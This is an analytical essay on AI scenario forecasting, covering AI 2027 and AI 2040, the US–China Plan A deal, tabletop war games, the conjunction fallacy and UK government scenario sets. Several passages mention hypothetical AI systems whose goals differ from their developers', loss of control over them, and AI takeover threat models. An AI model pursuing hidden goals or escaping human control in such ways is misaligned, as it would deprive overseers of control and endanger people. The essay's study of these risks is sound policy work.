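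Many proposals have trouble with the first question, including the many AI strategies that aim to beat China to AGI. The essayist Gwern Branwen asks what the United States would do next if it won by a year. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects, try to get rival AGIs banned, sell China a licence, or simply enjoy a year of fast growth until China caught up. These options lead to very different worlds, and a plan to win the race doesn't specify which one to pursue.

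The project applies the same question to laws that make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company uses an AI system called Agent-4 to do research 50 times as fast, without knowing whether the system shares its developers' goals. With a Chinese rival two months behind, the company can continue and perhaps lose control of Agent-4, or shut it down and lose the lead. Liability might have prevented some risky products earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma. A supporter of liability can answer that she is worried about criminals misusing AI, so a different scenario would be a fairer test. The project accepts this answer because the two sides are now arguing about which future is more likely.

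The question about equilibrium helps a writer notice when somebody in the story overlooks an obvious opportunity. While working on an unpublished scenario at OpenAI, Kokotajlo realised that once one company starts an intelligence explosion, its rivals have a new reason to call for regulation, because they are no longer winning. If the rivals stay quiet in a scenario, the writer needs to explain why.

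A reader objected in the comments that equilibrium is a poor guide to how governments behave, because leaders often act from pride or on a whim. The AI Futures Project partly allows for this by accepting that actors make mistakes and fail to coordinate, but it wants the writer to give the reason whenever somebody acts against their interests. This rule is sensible. A story can include an insulted president who rejects a good deal, but it shouldn't rely on a rival overlooking a chance to cheat.

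The project's best example comes from planning *AI 2040*, when the team wanted the United States and China to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. They asked whether each country would keep the agreement. Each would gain by secretly training a better model while the other stopped, so neither could rely on a promise. They would need technology to check what was happening in each other's data centres, and much of it didn't exist. The team revised an earlier part of the story to include an emergency programme to develop this technology. They also changed their advice for the present, because the programme would have to start well before any deal.

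In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander estimates that the technology would take one to two years to get ready. In *AI 2040*, voters choose between ambitious AI policies in the 2028 election, and the winner carries one out in 2029. If the technology takes two years and the deal needs it in 2029, work has to start in 2027, before the election creates the political will. Somebody must therefore fund the work while most politicians still have other priorities. Alexander has recommended grants to organisations that are developing the technology.

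A plan that passes this test isn't necessarily good. The AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint that a building firm submits with its bid. The client needs to see the blueprint, but it doesn't entitle the firm to the contract. Scenarios also take longer to read than a list of principles, can draw readers into arguments about minor details, and can make their writers overconfident. The project therefore advises choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible futures.

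### Testing a plan in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* applies this method to a complete plan and assumes good decisions only from the United States. Its central proposal, Plan A, is a deal in which the United States and China take control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all to data centres that both sides can inspect.

The writers then assume that China cheats as much as it can. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* gives their estimate that investigators could find 98.5% of existing chips, so China hides the other 1.5% and uses them to train a dangerous military AI. They calculate that this secret project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. This gives the plan a deadline, which the writers couldn't have worked out from an abstract call to "slow down AI". Because stopping AI for fifty years wouldn't work, the two countries raise a shared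 limit on AI capabilities step by step and pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems match the greatest human geniuses. They use these systems to work on making AI safe, and give AI final control over matters such as nuclear weapons in about 2040.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy needs. He reports that individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. Their analysis also puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. If the 48% assumes that both countries have already made the deal, the chance that the deal happens and still works ten years later is about 2–8%.

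The low chance of adoption is a weak objection to a recommendation. Kokotajlo, quoted by Zvi, answers that it is still good to recommend the right thing to people who probably won't listen. The 48% is a more serious objection because it concerns what would happen to people who did listen.

Friedman also argues that there may be no deal both countries would accept. Plan A appeals to China because Chinese companies get access to American algorithms and time to catch up, but Washington would be most likely to reject those terms. China, in turn, would probably reject a deal that kept America's lead. The scenario avoids this problem by assuming that the American president agrees, so it never tests whether the country that gives up most would accept the deal if it followed its own interests. That assumption is reasonable in advice to a president, but Congress, the courts and the companies that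 own the data centres would also have to go along, and they have interests of their own. Friedman would start with smaller steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections that either side could reverse.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement found another opportunity that nobody in the story takes. The government has strong reasons to take over the AI companies if voters fear them and candidates compete to offer the boldest solution, but the reader found no branch in which it does.

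Other critics use the project's own first question. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) considers a scene from 2031 in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to learn on the job. American regulators want to ban the method and Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree to a ban. Under Plan A, each country can also destroy much of the other's computing capacity if it accepts losing its own. The critic expects both governments to ask, before signing, how they would settle disputes without going that far, and finds no procedure for doing so in the plan.

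A co-author replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, and that even this loose arrangement would improve on the current situation. He may be right that it would be an improvement, but that doesn't help if governments refuse to sign without a procedure.

The same critic doubts that China would feel a need for the deal, since it is only about eight months behind in AI models and leads in many other industries. The author answered that if China caught up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal, because whichever side is behind has more to gain from one. But the side ahead then has less to gain, so the argument works best if the two are nearly level.

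The critic's last objection is that inspectors who can read what AI systems are doing in every large data centre could also spy on nearly everything in an economy that runs on AI. The author replied that the plan would still work if companies kept far more of their customers' AI use private. That would be a real concession, but the critic also worries that a government could start with the more private version and later abandon it.

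In the comments on the project's post, one reader argued that limits on data centres won't help if someone discovers a way to build superintelligence with very little computing power. He wanted researchers to keep such discoveries secret, with Chinese and American officials watching each other's laboratories. Another reader asked what would happen next, since both governments would know the method and either could use it without telling the other. The first admitted that this would still be very bad news and said the main benefit of secrecy would be delay. The exchange took only a few comments because both people were discussing a definite sequence of events.

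Many readers couldn't tell which parts of *AI 2040* were forecasts and which were hopes. Zvi reports that Richard Ngo, who had helped to improve the plan, criticised it for this under the title "Selective Optimism". Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, objected to the scenario format itself. In his view, scenarios fix their assumptions at the start, mix what is likely with what is desirable, and seem more coherent than they are because of their detail.

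In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the team admits that the mixing is a problem inherent to the format, and says they tried to reduce it with a separate document on their assumptions. They dispute Krier's claim that it is easy to write a scenario that favours a chosen outcome, because they often found that ideas they liked contradicted something else in the plan. Checking for consistency does rule out some stories, but a coherent story can still be far from the likely one. The two endings of *AI 2027*, for example, start from roughly the same premises and lead to opposite results.

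Ngo also advised removing the dates, so that readers wouldn't concentrate on 2040. Zvi disagrees, partly because critics would then complain that the plan had no dates. A writer could also state the intervals separately from the calendar dates. Much of Plan A depends on the secret project needing more than ten years, and if the deal began in 2032 instead of 2029, the deadline would also be three years later.

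### Playing the scenario out

Someone writing a scenario alone has to invent every actor's moves, and tends to give rivals the moves that suit the plot. In a tabletop exercise, a separate player represents each actor and tries to achieve that actor's goals. The AI Futures Project uses these games partly because they produce stories that are roughly in equilibrium.

The project has run its own game more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Players have included congressional staff, journalists, and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. The team chose this moment because it was the last point in the scenario they considered anywhere near a robust prediction, and because governments would soon start to consider extreme measures.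 Most games end with superintelligence, which does what people want in some games but not in others. Every game includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few end in a third world war.

These games produced one of the team's more surprising ideas, which no member had thought of before playing. Kokotajlo told Sun that some players asked their AI systems to invent a reliable lie detector. The American and Chinese governments could then question each other's leaders every day about whether anyone was breaking their treaty, which made the treaty much more credible. The president also used the device to test officials' loyalty and found that many had been pretending, which led to a coup and then a countercoup.

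Intelligence Rising is an older game about a race to build advanced AI, in which teams play technology companies and governments. It began as free role-play in 2018 and got fixed rules in 2019. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games, or almost 200 hours of play. An outside specialist gathered the three lead facilitators' recollections, and the paper groups them into twelve patterns.

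Espionage was widespread, and the theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events. Companies told governments that they cared about safety but often gave it low priority internally. They usually sided with their own country. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, so there was no single winner. Disruptions to the chip supply chain slowed AI progress but did not stop it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which was hard and usually happened only when governments imposed it.

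RAND's *Infinite Potential* (2026) addresses the narrower question of how to respond to a crisis caused by AI. It reports on 26 games that start with such a crisis, played by former officials, business leaders, people from civil society and AI policy experts. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could replace whole categories of workers much faster than retraining or unemployment programmes could react. They also noted that income tax would bring in less just as the public needed more help. They found no easy way to choose between faster adoption, which could worsen unrest at home, and slower adoption, which could mean falling behind China. RAND recommends that governments track jobs in real time and approve emergency spending in advance, to start once job losses pass a set level.

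| | AI Futures exercise | Intelligence Rising | RAND's 26 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Not given | September 2020 to July 2024 | April 2025 to May 2026 |
| Length of a game | 4 hours | About 4.5 hours on average | 2 hours |
| Size | 8–14 people | Four or more competing actors | Usually 10–16 people |
| Starting point | A superhuman coder exists and China has stolen it | A race to advanced AI | An economic or social crisis |
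| What players decide | What their company or government does | How to compete or cooperate | How to respond to the crisis |

### What a game can show about likelihood

Counting how often something happens in these games measures how often the game leads to it, so the result shouldn't be treated as a forecast. Suppose war breaks out in 3 games out of 30. That is 10%, though with so few games the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 27%. Playing a thousand more games would narrow the range, but the real probability of war could be well outside it.

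A game's starting point explains some of its results. Players of the AI Futures game begin with a theft that has already happened, so the cyberattacks that follow are no surprise. Intelligence Rising is about a race, and players usually raced. RAND's players were given a crisis and warned about its effects, which is little evidence of whether such a crisis will occur. An internal AI tool also summarised RAND's notes, and people then checked the summary.

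The players also affect the results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even Americans had trouble switching from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, so they are unlikely to portray China's leaders accurately. RAND partly avoided this problem in an earlier series by asking players to act as the senior officials who advise the president on national security. It also ran one scenario in that series four times. When the crisis stays the same, differences between games come mostly from the players.

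Somebody also has to decide what the technology can do. In the lie detector game, the organisers thought such a device was probably possible and let the players have it. The game showed how a working lie detector might affect treaties and coups, but it provided no evidence that anyone could build one.

Games are better at finding moves than at measuring how likely they are. If a player finds a way to gain by breaking a treaty, real governments might find it too, so the writer has to account for it in the scenario even if it came up only once. A game in which the treaty survives is weaker evidence, because a more inventive player might have broken it.

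Comparing two versions of a game can be more informative than counting the outcomes of one. An organiser could play 15 games in which countries can inspect each other's data centres and 15 in which they can't, keeping everything else the same. If the treaty lasted in 12 games of the first kind and 4 of the second, chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The game might still exaggerate how often treaties last, but it would probably do so in both versions, so the difference is more trustworthy than either count.

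## What added detail does to probability and judgement

War games and repeated drafts help a writer find moves she had missed, but each move she adds makes the whole story less likely to come true. By the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Every future in which an American company builds AGI in 2032 is also one in which somebody builds it in 2032, so the less detailed claim is at least as likely.

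A story becomes much less probable as uncertain steps are added. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is 0.8 to the power of 10, or about 11%.

| Steps in the story | 80% each | 90% each | 95% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 | 1% | 12% | 36% |

To have even odds of getting all ten steps right, the writer needs about a 93% chance of getting each one right. If the chance is 80% per step, the story in which every step goes as expected may still be the most likely single story, even though there is an 89% chance that at least one step goes differently.

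### Experiments on the conjunction rule

People often think the longer story is more likely. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, told 142 students about Linda, who was single, outspoken and very bright, and who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable, but 85% of the students chose it.

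Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. But when the shorter option was reworded to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of another group still rated the feminist version as more likely. Training in statistics helped, and 36% of 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the mistake on a similar test.

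Other psychologists have objected that "probable" has several everyday meanings, including "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman had also run an experiment that avoided the word. They offered 260 students a real or imaginary $25 if a sequence they chose came up on successive rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Nearly two-thirds bet on green-red-green-red-red-red rather than the same sequence without the first green, although the shorter sequence must come up whenever the longer one does. Students who played for real money did no better than the others.

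The experiments closest to scenario writing concerned possible events in 1983. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked some of 245 students to judge how likely an outcome was, and asked the rest to judge the same outcome with a cause attached. In July they repeated this with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work.

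| Who judged | Outcome | Added cause | Average for outcome alone | Average with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

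Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people naturally asking how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. The forecasters gave higher estimates because an invasion would have made a break in relations fairly likely, even though an invasion was improbable. In other problems, Tversky and Kahneman found that mentioning a cause tended to raise people's estimates when the cause was plausible but didn't come to mind on its own, which is the kind of cause a good scenario writer looks for.

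The forecasters in Istanbul each saw only one version, so the experiment doesn't show which group was wrong. If an invasion followed by a break in relations had a 0.47% chance, a break for any reason was at least that likely, and the group that answered 0.14% had overlooked an important way it could happen. A detailed story can inflate an estimate, but it can also correct one that was too low because forecasters had missed a way the event could happen.

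Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes about the dangers of AI, took the experiments as a warning about futurists. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to each prediction. Another essay, *Burdensome Details*, advises them to treat every detail as a burden and to ask separately what supports it. In the 2032 example, trends in AI research may support the claim that AI will automate that research, but the claim about accountants needs its own evidence.

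### What scenario exercises did to experts

Working through scenarios can lead experts to give probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Philip Tetlock found this in research for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), when he tested scenario consultants' claim that imagining many futures cures overconfidence. He had political experts work through scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the experts' probabilities for all the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise, as they should. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%. As the experts pictured ways each outcome could happen, they raised its probability without lowering the others.

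The experts had also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen. This error was worst among the specialists Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything, but here the hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the odd scenarios.

The 158% total is the stronger result because it would be a mistake whatever happened to Canada. The loss of accuracy depends on how two cases turned out, and if Canada had broken up, the exercise would have looked like good preparation. An expert can divide every probability by 1.58, which turns 40% into 25%, but this corrects only the total and doesn't show which outcomes the exercise inflated most.

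Scenario thinking does less harm when people also learn the arithmetic of probability. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, but warned them against incoherent stories and probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them, among other things, to check how often similar events had happened before and to average several estimates.

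The table shows average errors in the first week of a question. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

| How people forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, but seeing the crowd's forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| In teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, scenario training beat no training, and probability training beat scenario training. The differences were modest. The questions stayed open for only about 100 days on average, so the results may not carry over to scenarios that span years.

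### One story standing for many

Defenders of detailed scenarios accept the conjunction rule. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, Kokotajlo called the probability of the *AI 2027* story happening exactly as written "extremely small", but he expected many broad similarities between the story and what happens. On this view, a scenario represents many similar paths, which can be likely as a group even though each is unlikely.

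This view has some merit, because a scenario can be partly right. *Using scenarios to forecast outcomes of a refugee crisis* (Wicke et al., 2019) asked people to write scenarios about what would follow a Turkish ban on Syrian refugees entering the country. Participants' first scenarios contained between 0 and 17 forecasts. On average, 45% of the forecasts were accurate, regardless of how many a scenario contained. If ten such forecasts were independent, the chance of all ten coming true would be about 1 in 3,000, but on average four or five would come true.

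The defence fails when the writer doesn't specify which changes would leave the story essentially the same, because her supporters can later count almost any outcome as similar and her critics almost none. She can set those limits by widening the steps, for example by replacing "in 2029" with "between 2028 and 2031". If that raises the probability of each of ten steps from 80% to 95%, the probability of the whole story rises from 11% to 60%, though the story also rules out less.

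A family of scenarios can also be too broad to be useful. Someone who expects "something like *AI 2027*" still has to decide between its two opposite endings.

### Several paths to one outcome

It is also a mistake to treat the probability of one path to an outcome as the probability of the outcome itself. Suppose AGI could arrive by 2035 in 20 mutually exclusive ways, each with a 2% chance. The total is 40%, and a critic who refutes one of them lowers it only to 38%. Tversky and Kahneman also warned that people who judge probability by building scenarios tend to think an outcome that needs one series of likely steps is more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan.

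But the paths may depend on a common step. If all 20 need AI companies to keep buying more chips, and the chance of that is 30%, then the chance of AGI by 2035 can't be 40%. Listing more paths wouldn't help, since the same limit would apply to them.

The same argument applies to the opposite outcome. AGI could fail to arrive by 2035 because of a war, a ban, a shortage of chips or money, or methods that stop improving. People who list only one side's paths will find that side more convincing. People who list both can overestimate both, as Tetlock's experts did when they gave probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

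### Multiplying too many cautious guesses

Yudkowsky has also warned about the reverse error, which he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone divides an event into many stages, gives each a modest probability, multiplies them, and gets a tiny number that seems rigorous. His example was a forecast from August 2015 by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump won the nomination the following year.

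People get such numbers wrong partly because they don't really imagine that the earlier stages have happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that current methods are good enough to reach AGI. If they are, each of six steps towards it has a 90% chance of happening. If they aren't, each step has only a 40% chance. The first step then has a 50% chance overall (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4). A forecaster who gives all six steps the same 50% gets a 1.6% chance that they all happen.

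The correct answer is 11% (0.2 × 0.9^6 + 0.8 × 0.4^6), seven times as high. Each success is evidence that current methods are good enough, which makes the later steps more likely. After five successes, the sixth step has an 87% chance of succeeding.

People are also reluctant to give any stage a probability of 98% or 99%, even when that is warranted, so dividing an event into more stages lowers the estimate for the whole event. And they may leave out ways the event could happen without every stage.

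Multiplication still gives the right answer, however small, if each probability takes the earlier steps as given and the outcome requires every step. Silver's forecast is also a selected example, because people would have forgotten it if Trump had lost. Events with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty. Naming the fallacy is therefore not enough to dismiss a low product, but a writer can test it by dividing the same story into three stages instead of ten and checking whether she gets a similar number. If she doesn't, at least one set of guesses is wrong.

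### When readers take one date for the central forecast

A story also needs dates. In Sun's interview, Kokotajlo thought most readers understood that *AI 2027* was one possibility among many, but some still mistook the year in its title for the median of his and his colleagues' forecasts, when it was their mode.

The gap between the median and the mode can be large. Forecasters often use a lognormal distribution for the waiting time until arrival, because it never goes below zero and allows for very long waits. The logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, and the spread, σ, is its standard deviation. The mode is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²). With a median of 5 years and a spread of 0.8, the mode is 5 × e^(−0.64), or about 2.6 years.

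The table counts from 3 April 2025, when *AI 2027* came out. The distribution is an illustration, not the team's own.

| Measure | Years from publication | Date | Chance that AGI has arrived by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2.6 | November 2027 | 21% |
| Median | 5.0 | April 2030 | 50% |
| Mean | 6.9 | February 2032 | 66% |

This forecaster could honestly write a story set in 2027 while giving a 77% chance that AGI comes after that year. Even her most likely years, 2027 and 2028, get only about 13% each. Her median year, 2030, gets nearly 10%, so she could have set the story then without making its date much less likely.

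If the median stays fixed, greater uncertainty makes the mode earlier. With a median of 5 years, raising the spread from 0.8 to 1.2 moves the mode to June 2026. A forecaster who published the mode would therefore give a more alarming date as she became less sure.

Writing a scenario step by step can accidentally produce the same bias. Suppose the path to AGI has five sequential steps, and the length of each follows a lognormal distribution with a median of one year and a log standard deviation of 0.8. The most likely length of each step is just over six months. A scenario that gives every step that length reaches AGI in 2.6 years, but the average total is 6.9 years, because a step can run several years late but can't run more than a year early.

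### Predicting the end without the path

If each added step lowers a scenario's probability, a forecaster might do better to predict only the outcome. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take this position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, but that nobody can know when it will come or exactly how it would act. They compare this to an ice cube in hot water, which anyone can predict will melt even though no physicist can predict where each molecule will go. Likewise, a beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that she will lose without knowing which moves it will make.

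Such predictions work when nearly every path leads to the same outcome and there is good reason to believe it. For melting ice and losing to chess programs, the reason is that people have seen both happen many times. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the comparisons show how a prediction of this kind could be justified, but not that this one is. Yudkowsky and Soares have to establish by argument that such an AI would have goals people don't want and that people couldn't stop it. Critics dispute both claims, and the conclusion can't be more likely than the two together. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that these are general tendencies rather than steps in one particular story, but that is the point in dispute.

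A prediction of only the final outcome also gives little warning, because a reader in 2029 can't use it to check whether events are on course, and a government can't use it to decide what to do first. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares tell a long story about an AI called Sable and present it as an illustration rather than a prediction.

Kokotajlo and colleagues agree that the path is extremely hard to predict. They call their task "impossible" and compare it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that superhuman AI would be an even larger departure from the past. They described one path anyway, partly because doing so raised questions they hadn't considered. Kokotajlo told Sun that writing *What 2026 looks like* year by year made him ask what chatbots would say about their own feelings. He guessed that companies would train them to give dull official answers, and that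 users would then demand more personality.

Optimists who say "it will go fine" are also predicting an outcome, and Kokotajlo wants them to write down the path to it with at least a tenth of the detail in *AI 2027*, explaining how companies will make AI safe and who will decide what it values. He was disappointed that a post by OpenAI's Sam Altman gave dates for progress but said much less about these questions.

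Kokotajlo's examples are good evidence that writing out a path to an outcome produces ideas, but not that it improves the writer's estimate of how likely the outcome is. Tetlock's results suggest that it can make the estimate worse. The AI Futures Project itself warns of the simulation heuristic, the tendency to rate an event as more likely because it is easy to imagine. Somebody who has spent months on one future can imagine it more easily than any other. She can guard against this by writing down her probability for the outcome before she starts, and changing it later only if she can name the fact or argument that changed her mind.

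### Scenarios that influence the race

A published story can also change the events it describes. Kokotajlo told Sun he was worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* to raise money and go faster. They could also cite the Chinese rival in the story as a reason to cut corners on safety.

He gave two reasons for publishing anyway. He doubted that the scenario made much difference to the companies, which already want to race and would find another justification. He also thought the public needs to know where AI is heading in order to change course. He compared keeping quiet to refusing to tell passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff, for fear that the driver will speed up.

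The first reason is fairly convincing for the companies, whose staff knew these arguments long before 2025. It is weaker for investors and officials, who may be learning about the race from the scenario. Kokotajlo hopes the scenario will persuade outsiders to slow AI down, so he must accept that it could also persuade some of them to speed it up. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

Sun also asked whether AI models trained on stories about AI takeovers might learn to behave that way. Kokotajlo answered that a company whose AI is safe only if it hasn't read such stories is building it wrongly. He said the company should remove *AI 2027* from the training data and still not trust the AI. He compared it to a rocket that had raccoons living in its machinery, which an astronaut shouldn't board even after someone removes them. This is a good argument against relying on clean training data,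 but it doesn't show that publishing such stories is harmless, especially if companies are as careless as he fears.

A scenario's influence also makes it harder to judge later. If *AI 2027* alarmed governments into slowing AI down, the later events it describes wouldn't happen, and readers couldn't easily tell a successful warning from a bad forecast. The writer can reduce this problem by stating what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down, and giving the chance of a slowdown separately. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, but for a different reason: an official who knows only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether anything she does would change it.

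### Marking confidence and essential steps

Probabilities are hard to fit into a story. The AI Futures Project points out how awkward it would be to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI." Readers also can't see which details the ending depends on. The project's remedy is to put this information in footnotes, expandable boxes and separate documents. But many readers will skip these, so the writer should put the most important numbers at the top of the story: her median date, the chance that the main event happens by the date in the story, and the chance that the whole story happens.

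She can put the rest in a short table, like this one for the 2032 example. Its probabilities are invented, and they are written as counts of imagined futures because Tversky and Kahneman found that people break the conjunction rule much less often when they count cases.

| Claim | Chance, given the claims above | Futures left out of 1,000 | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system arrives by the end of 2032 | 25% | 250 | The main event comes later or never |
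| AI had taken over most of the company's AI research first | 70% | 175 | The system arrived by another path, and the early signs were misleading |
| The company is American | 80% | 140 | A different government is in charge |
| It runs at least 100,000 copies | 80% | 112 | The effects on jobs come more slowly |
| The number of American accountants falls by a fifth within two years | 20% | 22 | Only the forecast about jobs is wrong |

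The whole story has about a 2% chance of happening, although its main event has a 25% chance. After the date, the claim about accountants lowers the probability the most. Without that claim, the story would have an 11% chance.

To find the essential steps, the writer can delete each claim in turn and check whether the ending still follows. The essential steps depend on the story's purpose. A labour ministry needs the part about the accountants and may not care how the company built the system. Someone who wants to know whether AI research will speed up needs the second claim, and should drop the part about the accountants or move it to a footnote.

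## Building a set of contrasting scenarios

A single detailed scenario is too unlikely to be a government's only basis for planning, so planners usually prepare for several. If they pick the first few that come to mind, they tend to pick familiar ones. General morphological analysis makes the choice more systematic. The planner lists the factors that matter and the values each could take, writes out every combination, and crosses out those that don't make sense.

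### From 32 futures to five

The UK Government Office for Science used this method in 2023 to prepare material quickly for the AI Safety Summit that November. According to its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), officials began with 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which are very important and hard to predict. They then described two plausible extremes that each could reach by 2030.

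| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | Other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI improves gradually and only answers requests | Early AGI sets its own goals and improves itself |
| Access | Large companies control most systems | Start-ups and open-source developers compete |
| Safety | Safety work keeps pace with AI | Safety work falls behind |
| Use | AI plays a smaller part in daily life | AI is part of many daily routines |
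| Global cooperation | Countries regulate in different directions | Countries share resources and align their rules |

Five factors with two extremes each give 32 combinations. The officials checked all 40 pairs of extremes from different factors to see whether the two could occur together. Each impossible pair ruled out the eight combinations that contained it. This left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help choose the five most diverse and interesting.

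With so few factors, comparing pairs takes more work than reading through all 32 combinations. It saves work on larger problems, since six factors with five values each have 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs of values to check. However, a planner who checks only pairs will miss a contradiction that arises only when three factors combine.

The vote affected the result about as much as the logic did, removing eight of the 13 combinations that had passed the test. The officials also left out any largely pleasant future because they wanted scenarios that would strain policies. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 out of 5 for global cooperation.

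The final set also departed from the combinations that experts thought fitted together best. In the workshops, experts judged that slow progress in capability went most naturally with open access and weaker safety, but the slow scenario, "AI Disappoints", had tightly controlled access and fairly good safety. The method allows this because it removes only the least plausible combinations, so the combinations that remain aren't necessarily the most likely.

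### What changed in 2026

The first set was more than a year old when the government published it in April 2025. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced it in June 2026. The new set has six critical uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and groups its five scenarios into three trajectories by how capable AI becomes by 2030. In the first trajectory, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In the second, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks, and in the third, it outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

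| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | First | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | First | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Second | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Third | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. For example, Slow Burn's score for access is 2 in the office's list of changes but 3 in the scenario itself.

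The sixth uncertainty is job displacement. The office had counted it as part of adoption until reviewers' comments prompted a split, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to their jobs. The two middle scenarios, for example, have the same capability and widespread adoption, but in Augmented Growth people stay involved in most tasks and overall unemployment is stable, while in Transformation Economy firms automate many of the jobs that people can do remotely and only half of the workers they replace find new employment.

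The office added Augmented Growth to balance risks with opportunities. The new scenario replaced one about powerful but unpredictable open-source AI, whose main themes moved into Take-Off. The office revised the other four. It lowered Open Frontier's capability score from 3 to 1 so that the scenario would describe a slowdown. It raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, because AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms use it. This corrected an error in the 2023 scenario's logic that the pairwise test could not have detected, because the test used only the extremes and treated jobs and adoption as one factor.

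The old slow scenario, "AI Disappoints", needed the most rethinking. In 2023 the low extreme for capability in 2030 was AI limited to "call and response" under human supervision. AI had already passed that level by 2026, when companies had agents that worked for hours. In the new slow scenario, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, but by 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in software engineering. The office dropped the old name because it now considers a conclusive disappointment unlikely.

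### A consistency check on three factors

The consistency test is easiest to follow with three factors. The five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, come from a similar method, and the Centre for Future Generations has published some of the rules it used to discard combinations. Its factors are yes-or-no statements, including these:

- AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold.
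- The American and Chinese governments have each launched a huge project to beat the other to a decisive advantage in AI.
- Somebody has a method that reliably gives AI its developer's goals, even when people can no longer check its work (the centre calls this "scalable alignment").

One of the centre's rules excludes a government race without automated research, on the grounds that AI wouldn't become a top security priority without the fast gains that such research would bring. Another excludes futures with neither automated research nor scalable alignment, because weaker AI makes alignment less important.

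| Automated research | Government race | Scalable alignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Dropped by the second rule |
| No | No | Yes | Kept |
| No | Yes | No | Dropped by both rules |
| No | Yes | Yes | Dropped by the first rule |
| Yes | No | No | Kept |
| Yes | No | Yes | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | No | Kept |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Kept |

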